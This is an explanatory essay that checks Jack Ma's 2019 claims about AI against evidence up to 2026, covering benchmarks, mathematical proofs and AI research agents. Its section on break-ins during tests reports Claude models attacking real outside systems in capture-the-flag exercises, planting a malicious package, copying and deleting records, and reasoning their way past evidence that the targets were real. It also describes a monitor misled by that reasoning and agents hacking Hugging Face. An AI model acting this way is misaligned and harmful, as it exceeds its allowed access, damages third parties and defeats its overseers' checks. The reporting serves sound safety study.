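# Jack Ma's 2019 predictions about AI, checked against what happened

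## What Ma said about AI, from 2017 to 2026

Jack Ma is a Chinese businessman who co-founded the e-commerce company Alibaba. On 29 August 2019 he debated the future of artificial intelligence (AI) with Elon Musk, chief executive of the American electric-car maker Tesla, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Ma argued that AI was no threat, that humans would stay smarter than machines, and that people should work three days a week, four hours a day. Musk expected machines to surpass people in every way. More than seven years later, each of Ma's claims can be checked against evidence, but the headlines of the time are an unreliable record of what he claimed.

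### The debate in Shanghai

WAIC is a government-backed event, and 2019 was its second year. The first year drew 200,000 visitors, according to Xinhua's *Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (2019). Ma and Musk spoke at the opening ceremony, which was their first joint appearance according to Reuters' *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai* (2019). Wang's *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate on Humanity's Future* (2019) noted that Ma, still Alibaba's executive chairman, would give up the post in less than two weeks. The two men had 45 minutes and spent part of it on questions that Chinese internet users had sent in beforehand. They moved between AI, Mars, jobs, schooling and the human lifespan, and neither developed an argument at length.

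The fullest record is the transcript in Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, published on SHINE, an English-language news site in Shanghai. The transcript is rough in places. It quotes Ma as putting China's births at 1,800 a year, and elsewhere as speaking of 80 million new babies. A second record is therefore useful for checking the important lines, and one exists for most of them.

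Ma said, "I don't think artificial intelligence is a threat", and Reuters logged the same words from its own video. He argued that those who worried about AI had "college smartness", while "street smart" people like himself were never scared of it and thought it great fun. He later said that the disasters people feared from AI were really human mistakes, which humans would be able to correct. His view leaves room for AI to do harm, but only harm that people could put right.

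He was more absolute about control. He said he never thought about machines controlling human beings because "it's impossible". He argued that machines are human inventions and that "humans can never create another animal that is smarter than humans". He attributed this to "the science" but cited no research. Caixin Global's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) carried Bloomberg's lightly edited extracts, which have "another thing" where SHINE has "another animal". The difference could matter because a computer is not an animal, but the next exchange shows that Ma meant machines too. When Musk said that he very much disagreed, Ma asked him to name "animals or things" made by humans that were smarter than humans.

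This argument is weak, because the fact that people built something does not show that they will always outdo it. Musk answered with the programs that had beaten the best players at chess and Go. Ma replied that a computer may be "clever", but human beings are "much smarter". He described cleverness as academic and "knowledge-driven", and smartness as "experience-driven". He said that playing Go against a computer was as stupid as racing a car on foot. He added that people had designed these games for people, and that he would happily watch two computers fight each other.

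That distinction let Ma concede a great deal. He was sure that "the machine will be much more clever than human beings." He said computers already remembered better and calculated faster than people, and that people would invent tools far cleverer than computers. Near the end, he said AI would do better at anything with order and logic, while humans would keep the things without logic, such as love.

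Musk asked Ma to name one thing that humans did better than a computer, so that they could see whether that remained true. Ma did not name one at that point and repeated that computers were only one of many clever tools. He never offered a test that a machine could pass or fail, so anything a machine does can be dismissed as mere cleverness, and his claim that humans are smarter can't be disproved. A fair check has to define in advance what counts as smart. Possible criteria from Ma's own remarks are learning from experience, creativity, and wisdom, which he said comes from the heart.

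On jobs, Ma said people "should work three days a week, four hours a day", and Xinhua reported the same wording. He argued that AI would give people more time to enjoy "being human beings", as electricity had given them evenings for karaoke and dancing. His grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he himself about 300, so he thought his grandchildren would probably visit 3,000. He said people had feared for two hundred years that new technology would take all the jobs, and each time it had created more. He also expected people to live to 100 or 120 within the next 20 to 30 years, and AI to do the large amount of care work that nobody would want. His position was somewhat untidy, since he expected there to be enough jobs but also no need for many.

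Ma returned to the short week when discussing schools, which he said still trained children for the industrial age. He said every government should reform them over the next ten or twenty years, with more painting, singing and dancing, so that children could later find work and live on a three-day week. Otherwise, "we are all going to be in trouble". The twelve-hour week was a goal that depended on governments carrying out this reform, which they might not do. Ma had few doubts, saying "don't worry about it: we will change it."

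Early in the session he had also said that 99.99% of human predictions about the future are wrong and that the rest are right by accident. *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019) also recorded the remark. Musk asked whether that included this prediction, and Ma cheerfully agreed. The remark was half a joke, but it fits poorly with his use of "never" and "impossible" later in the conversation.

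### What the headlines dropped

Most readers saw the short work week presented as a forecast. Axios' *Jack Ma* (2019) had the headline "AI could enable a 12-hour work week". Bloomberg's *Jack Ma says 12 hour work week could be the norm* (Chen, 2019) and Fox Business' *Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma says artificial intelligence could cut work week* also used "could". Ma had said "should", so the headlines turned his view of how people ought to live into a prediction about what AI would do. None of them mentioned the school reform, though Fox Business quoted it further down. Its story also called Ma's remark about the short week a 180-degree turn, because in April he had declared 72-hour weeks "a huge blessing".

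Ma's claim about intelligence was also reported incompletely. CGTN (2019), the state broadcaster's English service, reported him as saying that computers can never surpass human intelligence. He did say something close to that, but CGTN left out his statement that machines would be much more clever than people. Without that statement, he seems to deny even that a computer can out-calculate a person.

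South China Morning Post's *AI face-off* quotes Ma as saying "we could end up with 12-hour work weeks", but this widely available quotation appears in neither SHINE's transcript nor Bloomberg's extracts. The reporter was probably paraphrasing inside quotation marks, as the newspaper's other quotations suggest. Where SHINE and China Daily both have Ma dismissing nearly all predictions about the future, the South China Morning Post has him saying that most projections "about AI" are wrong, which is a narrower and more ordinary remark. The 12-hour figure matches three days of four hours, but it is doubtful that Ma said "could end up", so the "should" sentence is the one to hold him to.

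### The forecasts of 2017, which had a date

Ma had already forecast shorter working hours in June 2017, when he told CNBC that within the next 30 years people would work only "four hours a day and maybe four days a week" (Segarra, 2017, *Jack Ma*). That comes to 16 hours a week by 2047. Again using his family as an example, he said that his grandfather worked 16 hours a day in the fields and thought himself very busy, and that people now think the same while working eight hours a day, five days a week.

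In the same interview he said that "humans will win" against machines, but that the new technology "may cause the Third World War". He reasoned that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War and the second had caused the Second (Axios, *Jack Ma*, 2017). He expected the next 30 years to be "painful" and said the time to prepare was now, before things went wrong. His tone was much darker than in Shanghai, but both times he feared what people would do to one another under the strain of new technology, rather than the technology itself.

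By October 2017 Ma was predicting a shorter working week. In a keynote speech at Alibaba Cloud's Computing Conference in Hangzhou, he said that at some point in the next 30 years people would work three to four hours a day, three days a week. South China Morning Post's *The simple reason technology will never replace humans, according to Jack Ma* reports these figures and discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The Star's *Jack Ma* (2017) also covered the conference. Ma therefore gave the 12-hour figure before his debate with Musk, but as the upper end of a range of 9 to 12 hours, with a deadline of 2047. He also told the audience that when this happened they would be "even busier than you are today". On that view, people could work fewer hours and still be busy if they filled the freed time with travel, study or projects of their own. Official statistics on paid hours would show the shorter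 working week but not these other activities.

Ma made an early version of the claim about smartness in the same speech. He said people would "always surpass machines" because they possess wisdom, and that AlphaGo, the Go program, ought to be playing AlphaGo 2.0. A month earlier, according to WRAL TechWire's *Jack Ma we need to stop training our kids for manufacturing jobs* (2017), he had said that machines would always do better at calculation but would never master wisdom or love.

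In January 2018, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Ma said nearly the reverse of what he would say in Shanghai nineteen months later. He called AI and big data "a threat to human beings" and said the computer "will always be smarter than you are", though never as wise (World Economic Forum, *Jack Ma on the IQ of love*, 2018). In Shanghai he called people "smart" and machines "clever", but his wording had changed more than his opinion, since both times he credited machines with knowledge and people with wisdom. The change on "threat" is harder to explain. He may have meant a threat to livelihoods in Davos, where he also said that AI and robots would "kill a lot of jobs", whereas the question in Shanghai was whether machines would come to dominate people. Either way, his later flat statement that AI is no threat was not a conviction he had held for years.

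### From 2020 to 2026

In a video message to a later WAIC, held during the Covid-19 pandemic, Ma said that machine intelligence must go hand in hand with human wisdom, according to *Jack Ma Calls for Wisdom and Innovation at World AI Conference* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site. After the Chinese authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he had also co-founded, in November 2020, he rarely spoke in public for several years.

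He spoke about AI again in December 2024, at Ant's 20th anniversary, saying it would bring changes "far beyond the imagination" over the next 20 years (Chen, 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). In April 2025 he told Alibaba's staff that AI should serve people, not replace them. *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We're not trying to make machines more like humans." He had told CNBC much the same in 2017. This time, however, he also wanted machines that could understand humans and "think like us", which is harder to reconcile with his 2019 description of the computer as "just a toy".

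In 2026 he spoke mostly about schools. In January he told a rural education charity online that the question was no longer whether to use AI but how to teach children to use it well, and that children should stop competing with machines at calculation and memorisation, TechNode reported. On 3 March he went with the heads of Alibaba and Ant to a private school in Hangzhou that he and other Alibaba partners had founded. Chen (2026), in *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*, paraphrases him as saying there that AI had arrived with stunning speed, that its effect on society exceeded all expectations, and that no one was truly prepared. Peng's account, in *Jack Ma makes rare appearance with Alibaba leadership to discuss AI*, agrees in substance. Ma said, "This change will come very quickly", and added that people needed to act fast and help children learn to coexist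 with AI.

The two accounts differ on what was said about working hours at the same meeting. Chen wrote that "the attendees" as a group thought AI would greatly reduce working hours, greatly increase wealth, and end many occupations. Peng attributed a weaker claim to Ma himself, that AI could reduce traditional working hours. Neither quoted the remark directly or gave a number of hours or a date. The safest reading is that it was the group's view, and that Ma took a leading part in the discussion. It shows that in 2026 the people around him still expected shorter hours, but not that he still stood by the twelve-hour figure.

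Compared with the 2019 debate, Ma's mood has changed more than his views. His advice on schooling is almost word for word the same, including the music and art. But in 2019 he told people not to worry, since young people would find the solutions, and by 2026 he was telling teachers to hurry, though he still placed his hopes in the young. In the reports from 2024 to 2026, he neither repeats nor retracts his claim that machines smarter than humans are impossible. His successors at Alibaba talk quite differently. In September 2026 the company's chief executive said that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

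### Three claims to check

Three of Ma's claims are definite enough to compare with evidence. The strict readings in the table take his words at face value, and the loose ones allow for the concessions and conditions he attached. Only the 2017 forecasts have a deadline, and it is more than 20 years away, so records of working time can so far show at most whether hours are changing fast enough to meet it.

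| Claim | Ma's wording | Strict reading | Loose reading | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay smarter | Humans "can never create" anything smarter than themselves (2019) | No AI system ever exceeds people in overall intellectual ability | Machines win on knowledge, memory and calculation; people keep the lead in creativity, wisdom and learning from experience | None: "never" |
| AI is no threat | "I don't think artificial intelligence is a threat"; control by machines is "impossible" (2019) | AI poses no serious danger, and there is no real chance of people losing control of it | AI does some harm, but people correct the mistakes and stay in control | None |
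| The 12-hour week | People "should work three days a week, four hours a day" (2019); 16 hours, later 9 to 12, as a forecast (2017) | Average weekly hours fall to about 12, or to 16 on the June 2017 version | AI makes much shorter hours possible, and hours fall clearly where schools and governments adapt | 2019: none for the week itself, but school reform within 10 to 20 years (2029 to 2039). 2017: within 30 years (2047) |

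## Tests of ability: have humans stayed smarter?

Ma's only real argument that humans would stay smarter than machines was that humans had made the machines. He put it several ways during the debate. According to Boreham and Ding's transcript, he told Musk that he had never seen a computer invent a human being, and that "man cannot even make a mosquito". The mosquito is a poor example, because people can outdo a living thing without being able to copy it. Aircraft have flown faster than pigeons for about a century, though nobody can build a pigeon. The general idea that a maker must be at least as capable as the thing made sounds more plausible, and the game of Go is a good test of it.

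### The maker argument and the game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Musk reminded Ma that AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Lee. Aja Huang, the programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, was a strong amateur.

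Musk added that AlphaZero had gone on to beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. The winner was actually AlphaGo Zero, but this result weakens Ma's argument more than the first. The original AlphaGo had studied games between human experts, so one could say it had borrowed human skill. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. Its builders had to know how to make a program that would learn, but they didn't need to know how to play like a champion.

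AlphaGo Zero also fits poorly with Ma's distinction between "clever" machines, driven by knowledge, and "smart" humans, driven by experience. The program learned all its strategy from experience, so by Ma's own definition it was smart, though only at Go.

Ma replied that playing Go against a computer was like racing a car on foot. He seems not to have noticed that, by making this comparison, he accepted that people can build something that beats them at the task it was built for. To save his argument, he needed to explain why people can build machines that are faster than themselves but not machines that are more intelligent, and he gave no explanation. He was left with advice not to compete, which may be sensible for a Go player but has no bearing on who would win.

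A defender of Ma could still say that Go is one narrow skill, just as a car can only drive. Ma's claim was about being smarter overall, so testing it requires evidence from many kinds of task, including the ones he thought humans would keep.

### Programming and mathematics

At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading competition for university programmers, a system from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, solved all 12 problems. The best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

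Change has been faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its hardest problems are in Tier 4, which the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

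Every benchmark problem of this kind has a known answer, so a high score shows that a machine can match the experts who set the problems, across more fields than any one of them could cover. Showing that a machine can go further than the experts requires problems that nobody has solved.

The most famous of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown* how the proof had unsettled many people in the AI industry. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly, and a smooth formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula overestimates this by only 38,263.

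Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is a statement about where a particular function equals zero. For primes, it means that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a trillion is a million. Computers could check this only up to some limit, which left open the possibility of a failure beyond it. Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, credits the proof to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Because they worked together, the proof doesn't show how either would have done alone.

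Another 2026 result is easier to credit to a machine. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) lists the cycle double cover conjecture among the long-standing problems that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved. The conjecture is that any network of points joined by links has a set of loops that covers every link exactly twice, as long as no single link is all that holds two parts of the network together. On a flat map, every border lies between two countries, so tracing the outline of each country, and of the area outside them all, covers every border exactly twice. The conjecture extends this to networks that cannot be drawn flat.

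AI makes mistakes in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October 2026, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks…* (2026). Human mathematicians make sign errors too, so this is a reason to check the proofs but not evidence that people are better at mathematics.

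Ma could accept nearly all of this, since he had already conceded to machines anything with order and logic, and mathematics depends on both. The results fit less well with his description of cleverness as "knowledge-driven", because nobody had written a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture that a model could look up.

### Learning from experience

The model that proved the conjecture did badly at the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The benchmark is the closest thing available to a test of Ma's "experience-driven" smartness. It has 135 small games without instructions. Players have to press buttons, see what happens, work out the rules and the goal, and then use what they learned on one level to get through the next.

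*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they beat. Each person had one attempt at each game they played. The foundation revised or dropped games that proved too hard, and kept those that at least two people had beaten. The human score of 100% therefore means that each game was beaten by someone, and most individuals did much worse. In the published results for 25 of the games, players won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game only 2 of 14 succeeded.

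The score means something different for AI systems, which get 100% if they complete every level in no more moves than the median human player needed. The foundation first used the second-best player as its standard, but relaxed this because one lucky run could set an unreasonable target.

By December 2026 the best models had closed most of the gap, though how much they closed depends on what information they keep between moves. In the foundation's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", software tailored to a company's own model, it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

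| System | When | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI at launch | March 2026 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) argued in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the gap between the columns was a reason to discount the higher number. That is fair when comparing companies, since the standard setup is the same for all of them. It is less convincing when comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but OpenAI had shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

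The clearest comparison with people is the number of moves. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. In this narrow sense, machines now learn from experience better than a typical person does, which was not true nine months earlier.

The games are small, though, with clear rules and a definite way to win. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Ma was presumably thinking of the experience people gain from running a company or bringing up children. That would be hard to test, and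 a game that lasts a few minutes measures little of it. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test a different weakness, which it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Empathy and creativity

Ma said that wisdom and love are in the heart, and that machines have no heart. Psychologists can test emotional intelligence, though they can't measure love with a questionnaire. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six AI models, including ChatGPT and Claude. A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and asks which of several reactions would work best. The models chose the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people.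 The researchers also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals when more than 460 people took them.

The human average came from earlier studies that had used the same tests, so people and the AI models didn't take them under the same conditions. That difference can't easily explain a 25-point gap. The bigger limitation is that the tests measure knowledge about emotions. A person or a machine can pick the kindest answer without caring about the colleague. Ma could fairly call a high score mere cleverness, because no test score shows whether the test-taker feels anything. But if empathy means knowing what will help an upset person, his confidence that people would keep the lead looks misplaced.

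The evidence on creativity supports Ma better. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people at naming ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A computer scored how far apart the meanings were. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, beat the average person. But the more creative half of the people beat every model on average, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin. The researchers found a similar pattern in short pieces of writing.

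This supports a modest version of Ma's claim, in which the most creative people stay ahead and the average person does not. The support is now weak, because the models were several generations old when the study came out and finding ten unrelated nouns is very different from having a good idea. A new mathematical proof is stronger evidence of creativity than any word list, and machines were producing such proofs by 2026. Neither study addresses whether machines can write a novel that people still want to read in fifty years.

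### Where people still steer, and Musk's prediction

Musk's forecast was as absolute as Ma's. He said computers would soon surpass people "in every single way", and he guaranteed it unless civilization ended first. He also expected the last human job to be writing AI software, until AI wrote its own. AI companies now publish figures on how far this has gone.

OpenAI hands many research tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer. Its study *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that, without any help, the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI pointed out that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. These figures show how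 often OpenAI's agents can finish tasks without help, but they don't directly show whether agents are smarter than people, who wouldn't finish every task either.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, in which a model learns from data, but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. People also set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

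The human lead looks most solid in judgment, but it is shrinking. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine output. They traced a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

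Other laboratories describe a similar mixture. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still needed to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In what Musk called the last job, AI has taken over much of the code writing but far less of the decision-making.

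Musk was wrong if "soon" meant within seven years, because people still do some things better. But he never gave a date, and the range of intellectual work in which humans beat computers has kept shrinking, as he said. Ma's "never" looks weaker. The strict version of his claim has not yet failed outright, because nobody has shown that a machine exceeds people in overall ability. But for it to hold, there must be some ability that machines can't acquire. The best remaining candidate is research judgment, and even in research, Codex has begun to help with the key insights.

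### What Alibaba's leaders now expect

Ma's old company, Alibaba, is working towards the thing he called impossible. In September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, forecast that machines would do 1,000 times as much thinking as all humans combined. Wu put machines' share of all thinking at under 3% today and said they would eventually handle 99.9% of cognitive work, much as they already do 99.9% of physical work, Yicai Global reported. The 1,000-fold forecast is about quantity, so a vast number of mediocre machines could fulfil it without any of them being smarter than a person.

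Wu also wants to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, by having models improve themselves. 李 (2026) explained in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that a model would find its own weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, build training data, judge the results and start again. Alibaba says that its model Qwen3.8-Max did this for more than a month with no human involvement and completed 33 useful rounds. The model's score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba had also used other training methods, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from self-improvement. If even a small part did, that would count against the maker argument, because the model would have gained ability that its makers had not worked out how to give it.

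Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, sounds much more like Ma. At a conference in Shanghai that same month, he told people not to pit themselves against AI, which he said would not, could not and should not replace them. 陈 (2026) reports in *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声* that he compared AI to the telescope, which reached further than the eye and seemed a challenge to people until they put it to use. Like Ma's car, the telescope outperforms its makers at one task. The comparison supports Wang's "should not" better than his "could not", because a telescope needs an astronomer to decide where to point it, whereas Alibaba is trying to build models that decide for themselves what to work on next.

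## Incidents and expert assessments: is AI a threat?

When Ma said that AI was no threat, he could have meant that it does no serious harm, that machines will never control people, or that people will correct whatever goes wrong. These claims need different evidence, since one bad accident would refute the first but not the second. Someone could expect many accidents and still trust people to correct them, which is closest to Ma's view. According to Boreham and Ding's transcript, he called errors and mistakes "the best assets of human lives".

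Ma was less sure about control than the word "impossible" suggests. Moments before using it, he had asked how people could "make sure that the machines are always the toys and tools", which implies that control could fail. He was also vague about who would do the correcting. When Musk warned that time was short, Ma replied that he let other people solve what he couldn't, and "if nobody can solve it, just let it be."

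### Why seven years without a catastrophe prove little

AI has caused no catastrophe since 2019, but that doesn't confirm Ma's view, because a threat is something that could happen. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5% every year, which most people would find alarming, the world would still have had a 70% chance of getting through seven years without one. Seven years without a catastrophe is evidence against a very high risk, but it can't rule out a moderate one. AI models have also changed since 2019, when none could operate a computer by itself for a whole day, so the early years provide little evidence about models that can.

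Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Nobody can demonstrate that the risk is high either. Until better measures exist, the available evidence is the record of smaller harms and the judgement of people who have examined the systems closely.

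### Four break-ins during tests

Some of the best-documented harm comes from Anthropic's own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also hadn't specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

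| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
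| An internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts unrelated to the test | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its error and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

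Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which the company calls "biased reasoning". It also found "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Both are misaligned behaviour, which goes against what an AI system's developers or users intend.

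Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, worked together or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that machines seek power, but they do count against the claim that AI does no serious harm. They also show that a machine can operate outside human control for many hours without taking control of people.

Ma could argue, with some justification, that a human error caused the trouble and that humans then corrected it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, and Anthropic notified those affected. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic's August 2026 post, describes monitors the company built to stop a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two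 newer models.

But the correction was slow and depended on people noticing. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 break-in, which happened in January, and the company found it only in August, while preparing records for outside investigators. An existing AI-based monitoring system would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers hid that reasoning, the system flagged about 50%.

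Anthropic had probably made matters worse by an earlier choice. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but it released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. As Ma said, people can learn from such a mistake, but in this case they learned after strangers' systems had been attacked.

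Incidents can also happen without a configuration error. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. OpenAI had a more serious incident in the summer, when hundreds of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that Anthropic had avoided an incident that severe partly through luck.

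### Attacks by people using AI

AI can also do harm while obeying its user. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, described attackers using software that lets AI agents hunt for weaknesses, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers had reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that, three weeks before the November announcement, officials had said the surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation.

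People also misuse AI for purposes other than hacking. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These were attempts that the company caught, so they are better evidence of what people try to do with AI than of how much damage they cause.

The NCSC's explanation of the attacks fits Ma's optimism quite well. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which suggests that the underlying problem is human neglect. The tools were also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect for now. Ma had also said that Ant Group taught machines "all the bad things that bad guys want to do" so that they could catch criminals. Defenders now do something similar on a larger scale.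 The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

However, preventable incidents may still happen, because many organisations don't take basic precautions they have known about for years. The NCSC pointed out that a forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years, whereas an AI agent can find it in minutes. That leaves people much less time to correct the mistake. One of the agency's technology chiefs, David Chismon, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on.

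### Why experts call the risk low

None of this harm was catastrophic, and experts who have looked for signs of worse harm mostly judge the present risk to be low. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but that these abilities were improving and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was.

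In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Its previous rating had been "very low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

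The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers had little reason to be harsher than the evidence required, so their doubts should be taken seriously.

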